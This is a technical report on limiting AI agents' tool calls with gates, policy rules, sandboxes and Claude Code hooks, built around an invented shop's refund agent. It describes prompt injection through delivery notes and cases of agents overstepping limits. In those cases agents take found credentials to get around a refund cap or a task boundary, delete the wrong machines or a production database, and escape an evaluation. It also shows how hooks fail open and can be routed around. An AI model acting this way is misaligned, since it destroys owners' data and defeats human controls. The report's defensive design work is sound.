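# Runtime constraints on AI agent tool calls: validation, clamping and sandboxing

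## What a tool call is and how it causes harm

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. On its own, the model produces only text. To look up an order, edit a file or send money, it writes a *tool call*, which is a request in an agreed format. The program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls is called the *host*, or harness.

Runtime constraints are limits that the host applies to a tool call after the model writes it and before it takes effect. The host can check the call's values, change them, refuse the call, or run it where it can do little damage. These limits matter most for *high-impact tools*, whose effects are costly, wide-reaching or hard to undo. Examples include payment, deletion and deployment tools, as well as a shell, which runs whatever command it receives.

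This report uses an invented online shop as its running example. The shop's support agent has three tools: `look_up_order` returns the record of an order, `issue_refund(order_id, amount_cents)` sends money back to a customer, and `run_command` runs a shell command on the shop's server. A customer paid $120, part of the order arrived broken, and the shop owes her $70. The shop caps the agent's refunds at $100 a day. The agent has already paid out $60 today, so it can refund only $40 of the $70 before reaching the cap.

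### From the model's text to the result

The developer first writes a schema for each tool, which states its name, its purpose and the type of each argument. The host sends the schemas to the model along with the conversation so far. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never receives the code behind a tool, only the schema and, later, the result. If the model's next output calls for a refund, it contains a structured block roughly like this:

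```json
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount_cents": 7000}}
```

No money has moved yet. The host parses the block to extract the tool's name and arguments. A well-designed host then passes the call to a *gate*, code outside the model that decides what happens to a call before it runs. The gate checks the call against a *policy*, which is a set of conditions called *rules*. One rule might be that `amount_cents` must not exceed what is left of the day's budget. If the gate lets the call through, the host runs the refund function with the shop's payment credentials. It then adds the function's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes either another call or a final answer.

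*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents this cycle as a short algorithm. The host adds each model output and tool result to a list of messages, and stops when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps. The paper compares this to an operating system, where an ordinary program cannot write to the disk directly and has to ask the kernel, the core of the system, which can refuse. In this analogy, the model is an untrusted user, the tools are system calls and the host is the kernel.

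This division of labour makes limits outside the model possible. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. Only ordinary code runs between parsing and execution, and a developer can make that code compare 7000 with 4000 and stop, whatever the model wrote or why. The model then receives the refusal like any other tool result. It may tell the customer that the refund has to wait, or it may write a different call that has the same effect.

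Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers, and execution is usually complete by the time the developer's program sees the response. A gate in the shop's host cannot stop these calls, so the shop can only choose whether to switch the tool on.

### Three sources of harm

Suppose a model is issuing a $70 refund and writes `amount_cents: 70`. The field takes cents, so the customer receives 70 cents. The goal and the tool are right, but the value is wrong. The call is well formed and the amount is far below any spending limit, so a cap on refunds would not catch the error. If the field took dollars and the model entered the amount in cents, the refund would be $7,000, and a cap would catch it.

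Real slips of this kind can do much more than $69.30 of damage. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files while working in Codex, the company's coding agent. Sottiaux said that, most often, the model had tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the variable that holds the home directory's location, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened mainly when users had given the agent full access and turned off its protections.

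In *prompt injection*, an outsider puts text in material the agent reads to steer it towards the outsider's goal. In the shop, `look_up_order` returns the delivery note that the buyer typed at checkout, and a dishonest buyer can use the note to tell the agent to issue a full refund. The host adds the note to the same list of messages that holds the shop's own instructions. Pirch and colleagues found that all four widely used agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. The agent might then call `issue_refund` for 12000 cents, which is exactly what the buyer paid, so the call looks like a normal refund.

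Models have become much better at resisting such text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which known attacks arrive inside search results and function call outputs. GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 out of 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.697, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, scored 0.910. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about one in eleven still worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can leave notes on many orders can try many times. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

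The remaining source of harm is a model that works around the gate to finish its task, without any slip or attacker. Suppose the gate refuses the $70 refund because only $40 is left. The model still has to refund the customer, so it uses `run_command` to search the server, finds the payment provider's key in a configuration file, and sends the $70 directly. The customer gets the right amount, but nobody authorised the model to send it that way. This case is awkward for the builder of a gate because the refusal itself leads the model to look for a way round.

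OpenAI describes very similar behaviour inside the company. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent was keeping a job running on a remote machine when the job could not read its cloud files. Without the user's authorisation, the agent searched hidden local caches for credentials, copied an access-token file to the machine and restarted the job. Another user had approved deleting three named virtual machines. When the agent could not find them, it substituted three others, killed the processes running there and force-removed working copies of code, which may have destroyed some uncommitted work. OpenAI attributes such cases mainly to the model's eagerness to finish and its tendency to treat any action as allowed unless clearly prohibited. In simulated internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though OpenAI calls the absolute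 rates low.

Later models have improved here too. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. But the problem persists at more than one company. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions", and in July 2026 models under test at OpenAI escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into other organisations' systems.

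### Two accidents

Alexey Grigorev, who teaches data engineering, lost a production database on the night of 26 February 2026 while using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. He published a timeline in his newsletter, alexeyondata, titled *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Terraform records what it has built in a *state file*. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer when he moved to a new one, so Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and began to build everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates.

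While that cleanup was running, Grigorev copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current one with it. It then proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform should remove what Terraform had made. He found this logical and let it run. But the state file now listed the real course platform, so the command deleted it, along with two and a half years of student submissions and all the automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

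Grigorev blames himself, and his account partly supports him, since the agent had earlier advised him to keep the two projects' infrastructure separate. The command itself is what should trouble anyone designing a gate. `terraform destroy` would have looked the same if it had removed only the duplicates, because the danger came from a file that the command does not mention.

In the second accident, on 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a small company that serves car-rental firms. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. It found an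 access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains, but the agent used it in a shell command that called Railway's deletion function. The command deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, gives the same sequence of events. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's interface honoured it as it would have honoured one from a deployment script. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest path through the product led to one with access to the whole account. After Crane published, Railway recovered the data. It now holds deletions made through that interface for 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

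In this accident, the agent used a borrowed token without authorisation and also made a plain error. When asked afterwards to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is itself model output and so is weak evidence of what produced the call, but the use of the borrowed token is on record.

### Why a written instruction is not a limit

PocketOS had written rules, and the agent quoted back one that said never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume, though a person would probably have understood that the same caution applied. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of the conversation, are "advisory, not enforcing".

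An instruction is text in the message list, and the model writes its next call in response to everything on that list. "Never refund more than the daily budget" makes an oversized refund less likely, but it can't block the call from reaching the payment provider. Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can outweigh an instruction. In a long session, the host may also drop the instruction when it shortens the conversation. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found this to be one of the causes in a study of 290 reports of file damage and leaks.

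Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a written rules file with a gate. The experiment gave coding agents small programming tasks with temptations, such as a forbidden but working route to a service or a powerful access token left in a file. In 90 steps behind a gate, agents attempted forbidden actions five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In seven of 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service.

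The gate worked, but the numbers are small and all five blocked attempts came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The experiment also can't show whether the rules file changes behaviour at such a boundary, because an error in Dhuri's script left the gate on in nearly every run where that comparison mattered. The file may have an effect, since OpenCode used a token it had found in all five of the runs without the file, but tried only once with it. That attempt used a different token, and the gate blocked it.

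The same file also had a harmful effect that Dhuri had not planned. One of its rules told agents to protect against duplicate requests, and another told them to do exactly what the task asked, which conflicted on these tasks. Three agents followed the task. Codex followed the duplicate-request rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. Instructions are still worth writing, because the gate has less to block when a model doesn't propose bad calls. But the four agents interpreted the same page of instructions in two different ways, so a shop cannot rely on instructions to enforce a spending limit.

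### What each defence does to the refund

*Normalisation* converts an argument to one standard form without changing what it refers to. If the model writes the order number as `a-1042` with a stray space after it, the host turns it into `A-1042`, so that every later check applies to the same order. Normalisation does not correct the 70-cent mistake, because 70 is already a whole number of cents.

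*Validation* checks whether a call satisfies the rules, without changing the call. A refund of 7000 cents ($70) passes a rule that caps refunds at the $120 the customer paid, but fails a rule that caps them at the $40 left in the budget.

*Clamping* replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest permitted one. The host would turn 7000 into 4000 and pay the customer $40. The call succeeds and stays within the budget, but the shop still owes her $30, and she may not find out unless the host reports the change. Clamping is the simplest case of *rewriting*, which is any change the host makes to a call's meaning.

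A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, write and connect to. If `run_command` runs inside a sandbox that holds no payment key and has no route to the payment provider, the model cannot send the $70 from there, however long it searches. The sandbox does not restrict `issue_refund`, which runs outside it.

A *permission model* determines who may use which tool or resource, through standing rules, limited credentials or human approval. The shop could withhold `run_command` from a support agent, or let the agent refund up to $50 on its own and send anything larger to a supervisor. The supervisor would then review the $70 refund, see that the shop owes the money, and decide whether to raise the day's budget.

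## Ranking tools by impact and writing the rules

Before writing any rules, the shop needs to know which tools need them most. Someone lists every tool the agent can call, with the credentials it uses, and asks four questions about each. Can the shop undo the tool's effects? How much could the shop lose? Do the effects reach anyone outside the shop? Can the tool read secrets?

The answers should describe the worst call that the tool would accept, whatever the agent normally does with it. PocketOS's token for managing web domains, for example, could also delete its production database. The shop's answers look like this:

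| Tool | Undoing the effect | Largest possible loss | Reach outside the shop | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `run_command` | Often impossible, since a command can delete files and their backups | Everything the server's credentials can touch | Any address the server can connect to | Can read the payment key and all customer files |
| `issue_refund` | Only if the customer sends the money back | Whatever the payment provider will pay out | Sends money to an outside account | Uses the payment key but never shows it to the model |
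| `look_up_order` | Nothing to undo | Exposure of customers' records | None directly, but the agent may repeat what it reads | Returns names, addresses and purchases |

The worst of the four answers about a tool should set its rank, because one serious risk can ruin the shop even if the other three answers look safe. `run_command` ranks first and `issue_refund` second. If the shop withholds `run_command` from the support agent, it can put most of its rule-writing effort into refunds.

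Some systems build a simple ranking into their rules. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary code to label each action as high-risk or not and as outbound or not. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) separates tools that change records from tools that only read them, and asks for the customer's confirmation only before a change.

Tools that only read still need some rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer asked to return a camera. The agent read her order and told her its details without first confirming her identity, which the retailer's policy required. Nothing in the database changed, but anyone who had the order number could have learned the same details.

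### Five forms of rule

Here are five rules for `issue_refund`, one of each common form, in plain notation:

```text
Limit on an argument   amount_cents is between 1 and 10000
Current records        amount_cents <= paid(order_id) - refunded(order_id)
Order of calls         an earlier look_up_order(order_id) found the order
Cumulative budget      refunded_today() + amount_cents <= 10000
Origin of a value      order_id appears in the customer's own messages
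```

If the customer typed her order number and the agent looked up the order, her $70 refund satisfies every rule except the budget, because 6000 + 7000 cents is more than 10000 cents.

Checking the argument limit requires only the call, while checking the rule on records also requires the shop's database. As written, all five rules allow the mistaken 70-cent refund. If the returns desk records what the shop owes on each order, the records rule can require the refund to equal that amount. This would block both the 70-cent refund and a refund prompted by text in a delivery note when the shop owes nothing on the order.

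Kamath and colleagues give an example of this kind of records rule from their system, Agent-C. A retailer's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In the test, a customer insisted on PayPal. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, tried to comply even though its system prompt contained the policy. With a rule comparing the requested payment method with the one on record, the agent refused and passed the customer to a human.

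A rule that requires an order lookup before a refund has to check that both calls name the same order and that the lookup succeeded. Otherwise, one lookup of any order would allow every refund. The rule that Kamath and colleagues wrote for the camera case requires that an earlier search for the customer's identity found someone, that this person owns the order, and that the order exists.

To enforce a budget, the gate has to keep a running total, because an agent can split a large payment into small ones. In one banking test by Yu and colleagues, an agent running Llama-3.3-70B followed injected instructions and sent $40,000 as four transfers of $10,000. A limit of $10,000 per transfer would have allowed all four.

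Rules about origin are the hardest to write well. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which records every message, tool call and result in a graph and links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Policies are in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. A rule against refunds influenced by a delivery note might look like this:

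```text
FromNote(e) :- DeliveryNote(e).
FromNote(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromNote(d).
Deny(a)     :- Refund(a), FromNote(a).
```

The first line labels the delivery note. The second spreads the label to anything that depends, directly or indirectly, on a labelled event, and the third denies any refund that carries the label. But this rule is too strict for the shop. The ordering rule makes the agent look up an order before refunding it, and the lookup returns the delivery note, so the gate would refuse every refund on an order with a note.

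The rule in the list of five avoids this by checking only where `order_id` came from. If a note on one order contains an instruction to refund a different order, the gate blocks that refund, while ordinary refunds go through. A note can still influence the agent's other choices, such as the refund amount.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the same trade-off on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injected instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. In one configuration without FORGE, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. A policy that blocked consequential calls whenever untrusted text had entered the context cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. With a policy that checked individual actions and arguments, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.

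### How rules combine

A *permit* lets a matching call through, a *requirement* is a condition that must hold, and a *prohibition* blocks a matching call. Under default denial, the gate blocks any call that no permit covers:

> A call runs only if at least one permit matches, every requirement holds and no prohibition matches.

If a developer adds a tool and forgets to write rules for it, the agent cannot use it, so the shop learns of the mistake from a failed task rather than after a loss.

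*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) denies tool calls by default and checks prohibitions before permits. A permit can contain several conditions, all of which must hold, but a call needs to match only one permit. This makes it easy to write a policy that is weaker than it looks. If one permit allows refunds up to $100 and another allows refunds on orders the agent has looked up, a $5,000 refund on a looked-up order passes. Putting both conditions in the same permit prevents this.

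*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses the opposite default. If no rule fires, the action goes ahead, so a forgotten rule leaves the tool open. Each rule names a trigger, some checks and a response. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is a family member and asks the user if not. FORGE lets whoever deploys it choose the default, and a denial always overrides a permit.

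The choice between a requirement and a prohibition matters most when a fact is missing. Suppose the shop's database is down and the gate cannot read today's total. The rule "Block if the total would exceed $100" lets the refund through, because the gate cannot tell that the total would exceed the limit. Under "Require that the total stays within $100", the gate blocks the refund because it cannot confirm the total. For this reason, Yu and colleagues prefer to write confirmation and authorisation rules as requirements.

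Larger systems combine rules in layers. Zhang and colleagues first limit a task to the tools and resources it needs. They then add prohibitions that apply to every task, and requirements for doubtful cases, such as an argument of uncertain origin. Shi and colleagues give fixed rules priority over task-specific ones, so that no task can override a fixed prohibition. But in their algorithm, a fixed rule that permits a call also ends the check. If the shop permits all refunds in the fixed layer, a narrower rule for today's task never runs.

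### Writing rules by hand or for one task

The simplest way to produce rules is to have an engineer write them. Wang and colleagues did this for an agent that runs code, and report that their rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions on a dataset with 25 categories of risk and 30 test cases in each. Because they wrote the rules from the dataset's own risk descriptions, the result mainly shows that their rule language can express such rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules would catch dangers nobody described in advance.

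OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, also wrote rules from a tenth of the examples, and these were tested on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. For a household robot, 96% of the actions the rules flagged were truly hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. If actions that match no rule are allowed by default, the robot would carry out every hazardous action the rules missed.

Hand-written rules can also draw on the history of the conversation, as they do in FORGE and Agent-C. Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, checks a call while the model is still generating it and makes the model try again if the call breaks a rule. In tests of retail and airline agents, it raised compliance with the encoded policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks.

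A fixed set of rules has to allow for every task the agent might receive. Shi and colleagues instead narrow the rules to the current task. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A model reads only the user's request and drafts a policy that permits one action, searching for that email. The agent then finds that the list calls for posting a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post messages.

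A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, then compares the calls that the two policies allow. A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy P′ adds no permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise, it adds permissions and needs approval. If an injected email later causes the model to propose a policy that permits forwarding the inbox to a stranger, the solver detects the added permission and the approver can refuse it.

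With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion in that test, to imitate a careless user. Without any updates, the first policy cut the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from the policy that the model drafted before it saw any untrusted text. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates were expansions.

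A policy drawn from the user's request can fail if the request leaves out facts the policy needs. When Yu and colleagues compared Progent with their own system on AgentDojo's banking tasks, 5.6% of attacks succeeded against Progent. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A policy drawn from that request cannot tell the right account from the attacker's.

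ActGov prepares most of its rules before deployment. A model drafts them from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and records of failed defences. A solver checks for any combination of facts that would break a fixed safety condition, and administrators review the result. Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a benchmark where the right action often depends on what the agent finds along the way. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, ActGov reduced successful attacks from 8.6% to 0.7%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 76.7% to 60.0%. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the agent completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn's tasks. An organisation that adopts such a system should expect to redo the rules for its own tools.

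### Compiling a written policy

Many companies already have a written policy, and a model can turn it into rules. NOMOS does this in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A model rewrites each clause in the form "block when this condition holds", choosing the condition from a list that a person prepared. It goes through the policy five times.
3. Ordinary code compares each candidate rule with the tools' schemas, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps those that appear in most of the five runs.
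4. Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and logs every repair and rejection.

Yu and colleagues then replay the rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had no gate. They flag a rule for repair if it would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful conversations, since such a rule probably blocks legitimate work.

For an airline's policy, the model produced 79 candidate rules, which were reduced to ten. Of the 79, 42 were harmless duplicates from the repeated runs, but 29 had structural defects. For a retailer, 53 candidates were reduced to five rules, and seven of the candidates had defects. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work at all.

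They tested the finished rules on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations under a company policy. An agent running gemma-4-26B, a small open model, attempted 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. They counted violations with separate hand-written sets of 16 and 11 rules so that the gate wouldn't be judged by its own rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no gate | NOMOS, retail |
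|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-changing calls that ran | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

On the airline tasks, the agent made a third as many changes and still completed at least as many tasks, because the forbidden changes had been causing tasks to fail. Neither difference in the bottom row is statistically significant, although the airline agent did become significantly more consistent over repeated attempts. A stronger model would break fewer rules to begin with, so it would have less to gain. The code is proprietary, but Yu and colleagues publish every rule they enforced.

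In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) aim for a stronger guarantee. One model call drafts a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, and another drafts formal conditions that the function must meet. A validation step then asks the user about ambiguities in the original request, or picks the most likely interpretation if no user is available. Next, a model writes tests, and the system revises the function until it passes them.

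Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove {C_pre} p {C_post}, which means that whenever the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another revision.

The main test used Agent Security Bench, which attacks ten agents through the user's prompt, tool results, the agent's memory and hidden triggers in its planning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average attack success rate fell from 51.9% to zero, and completed tasks rose from 42.1% to 63.3%. When Miculicich and colleagues instead asked the same model whether each action complied with the policy, it also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of tasks.

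When VeriGuard's stages were added one at a time, drafting the function cut the rate of successful attacks to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before the formal proof. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that the proof stops additional attacks. The proof may still catch errors that these attacks do not exploit, but it covers only the function. When the agent runs, a model reads the conversation and fills in the function's arguments, and even a correct function will give the wrong answer if they are wrong.

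### How rules go wrong

Policies written for people leave many questions open, and someone at the company has to answer them before a model does. The airline's policy, for example, requires a customer's explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, but it leaves unclear whether one "yes" covers two changes that the agent announced together. Yu and colleagues assumed that it does not, which gives a violation rate of 66.3% without a gate. If one "yes" does cover both changes, the rate falls to 36.8%.

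A model can also reverse the meaning of a clause. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time agents should send them. The rule passed every structural check, but the replay exposed the error because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

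Missing rules are harder to notice, since nothing fails, and enforcement can't make up for them. In the retail test, 40 violations got past the gate, and 21 of them broke two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. One of those clauses restricted where refunds could go. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking both that every requirement in the policy has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy.

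Some rules refer to arguments that the tool does not have. A requirement of this kind can never be satisfied, so it blocks the tool permanently, while a prohibition never takes effect. In one set of compiled rules, a ban on unknown recipients did nothing because it read an argument named `recipient`, but the email tool named its argument `recipients`. The same mistake let 15 of 105 attacks succeed in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. After it was fixed, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Comparing the argument names in the rules with the tool's schema finds this defect without running the agent.

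A rule can also block the tools needed to satisfy it. The retailer's policy required agents to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication. NOMOS removes such tools from the rule, but it checks rules one at a time, so two rules can still block each other.

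Finally, the gate should get its facts from a source other than the model. Suppose `issue_refund` had an argument called `supervisor_approved`. A model that had read an injected note could set it to true, and a rule that relied on the argument would allow the refund. The gate should check for the approval in the system where supervisors record it. Yu and colleagues accept facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from what the agent writes.

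Even then, an attacker may be able to plant a fact. Their banking rule permits payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, so an attacker who sends the customer a small unexpected payment might become a permitted recipient. VeriGuard and ActGov both use a model to extract some facts from text, which gives an attacker another place to interfere.

### What a rule about tool calls cannot cover

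A gate checks only tool calls, so it cannot enforce a clause about what the agent says. In one AgentDojo attack, the attacker only wants the agent to recommend a particular hotel. The agent does this in its final answer, so there is no call to block. A rule on calls also cannot make the agent choose well among permitted options. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that trick an agent into favouring one seller's product, because the agent is permitted to buy any of the products.

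Some clauses combine a part that code can check with a part that needs judgement. For example, the airline's agents must list the details of a change and then obtain a "yes". Code can find the "yes", but Yu and colleagues treat the listing as something a machine cannot check. A model could judge the listing, but the decision would then depend on a model again. Words such as "reasonable" and "exceptional" cause the same problem unless the company replaces them with a figure or sends the case to a person.

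A gate also cannot make an agent take a step the agent has skipped. If the shop's policy requires the agent to offer a replacement before a refund, and the offer is only a sentence in the chat, there is no tool call for the gate to check. The shop could add an `offer_replacement` tool that sends the offer and records the customer's answer. An ordering rule could then hold the refund until that record exists.

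## Placing the gate where every call must pass

The shop's budget rule covers `issue_refund`, but not a payment that the agent sends through `run_command`. Before relying on any rule, the shop has to know which actions reach the gate.

Computer security faced this problem long before AI agents. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices. He set three requirements for the code that does the checking. It must run on every access, a property engineers now call *complete mediation*. The programs it controls must not be able to alter it. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

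For the shop, complete mediation means no refund goes out without a budget check. Resistance to tampering means the agent cannot edit the gate's code, its settings or the total it reads. The size requirement is easier to meet with a short function that compares two numbers than with a model that reads the whole conversation and judges the refund.

### Five places for a gate

A developer can put a gate at five points between the model's text and its effect:

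| Place | What it can check | What it misses | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| During generation | The call as the model writes it | Actions by scripts, people and other models | Whoever runs the model |
| Hook in the host | The tool's name and arguments, and the conversation | Anything that happens without a tool call in this host | Whoever can edit the host's settings |
| Proxy before a tool server | Every request sent through it, from any agent | The host's built-in tools, and direct connections to the server | Whoever configures the agents' connections |
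| Inside the tool or service | Every request it carries out, against its own records | The user's intention, and other services with the same effect | The tool's developer or the service's owner |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections | The meaning of a request, such as the amount of a refund | The machine's administrator |

Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C works during generation, making the model rewrite any forbidden call before the host receives it. A hook may still alter a permitted call afterwards. Agent-C also can't check refunds issued by a nightly script, because no model generates them, so a shop that runs such a script would need another gate later in the call path.

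Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tool servers. A proxy in front of such a server can apply one policy to every agent in a company. The server must accept connections only from the proxy, or an agent with a shell could contact it directly.

A gate inside a tool also has to be deep enough that the agent can't go around it. If the shop puts its budget check in the `issue_refund` function, an agent can avoid the check by taking the key and contacting the payment provider directly. If the payment provider caps how much the key can send in a day, the cap applies either way. In the PocketOS accident, Railway's interface was the last place where a check could have stopped the deletion.

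### Hooks in Claude Code

A *hook* is code that the developer writes and the host runs at a fixed point in its work. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes the hooks in Claude Code in unusual detail, including how they fail. The most important hook for a gate is `PreToolUse`, which runs after the model has written a call and before the tool starts. A pattern called a *matcher* selects the tools that trigger it.

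The hook can return four decisions. If several hooks match the same call, they run in parallel, and the decision highest on this list wins:

1. `deny` stops the call and gives the model the reason.
2. `defer` ends the turn so that another program can resume the call later.
3. `ask` shows the call to the user for confirmation.
4. `allow` skips the usual permission prompt.

When a hook returns `allow`, Claude Code still applies any rules in its permission settings that deny the call or require a prompt. If the hook returns no decision, Claude Code runs its normal permission checks.

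`defer` is a poor choice for a hook that has to stop a call. It works only when another program runs Claude Code without an interactive session, and only if the model makes a single call in that turn. If the model makes two calls at once, Claude Code ignores the `defer` and sends the call through the normal checks.

Claude Code also gives the hook the path to the conversation's transcript, which a rule might need to check where a value came from. But Claude Code writes the transcript with a delay, so the newest messages may be missing. If the shop's hook searched the transcript for an order number, it could refuse a refund that the customer had requested seconds earlier.

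### When the gate itself breaks

When a gate breaks, it either blocks the call (*fails closed*) or lets it through (*fails open*). Most hooks in Claude Code fail open unless the developer changes a setting.

When a hook is a script, Claude Code reads its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 0 means success, and code 2 blocks the call even if the script also printed `allow`. Any other code counts as a non-blocking error, and the call goes on to the normal permission checks unless the script printed a valid decision. Unix programs usually return 1 when they fail, so a gate that crashes tends to let the call continue.

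The result is the same if a script runs past its time limit, ten minutes by default, or if the settings contain a mistyped path to it. With a mistyped path, the script never runs, and the only sign is an error notice in the transcript.

Claude Code treats a broken hook as one that made no decision. This suits hooks that only log calls or tidy up code, where a small bug should not halt the agent's work. For a spending limit it is the wrong default, and setting `onFailure` to `"block"` reverses it. If the shop ran its agent in Claude Code and provided the refund tool through an MCP server named `shop`, the entry might look like this:

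```json
"PreToolUse": [{
  "matcher": "mcp__shop__issue_refund|Bash|PowerShell",
  "hooks": [{
    "type": "command",
    "command": "/opt/gate/check_call",
    "args": [],
    "onFailure": "block"
  }]
}]
```

Claude Code now blocks the call if the script cannot start, times out, returns a code other than 0 or 2, or prints a malformed decision. But the call still goes through if the script prints "deny" as plain text and returns 0, because Claude Code treats that as a success with no decision.

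The setting requires version 2.1.295 or later and applies to scripts and to hooks that send the call to a web address. Anthropic (2026) extended it on 3 November to callbacks in the Agent SDK, its library for building other agents. A hook that calls a tool on an MCP server still lets the call through if that server is not connected. Hooks that run in the background cannot block a call.

The defaults also differ between setups. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* explains that a `PreToolUse` callback in the Agent SDK blocks the call when it times out, but a script in the settings file does not. On Windows, a failed script can block the call if the machine lacks Git Bash, a Unix-style shell, but the same failure lets the call through once Git Bash is installed. A developer who tested the hook before installing Git Bash would not expect this change, so it is safer to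 set `onFailure` explicitly.

Failing closed has a drawback too, because a bug in the budget check would stop every refund until someone fixed it. The shop can accept that because a late refund is easier to put right than an unauthorised one.

### Routes around a hook

`PreToolUse` hooks run only when the model calls a tool. When a user types `@` and a file's name in a prompt, Claude Code inserts the file's contents while it builds the prompt. The model receives the file without a tool call, so a hook that guards file reading never runs. A permission rule that denies reading the file also blocks this insertion. From version 2.1.299, an administrator can also turn the insertion off.

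Skills, which are stored instructions for a task, have a similar gap. Anthropic notes that a hook on the Skill tool runs when the model invokes a skill, but not when the user types the skill's name. A hook on a separate event, `UserPromptExpansion`, runs for typed commands.

Matchers create another gap because they select tools by name, and several tools can have the same effect. A hook that matches only `Bash` does not run for commands in PowerShell, the standard Windows shell. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, Claude Code does not offer the Bash tool, so that hook never runs. Matching `Bash|PowerShell` fixes this.

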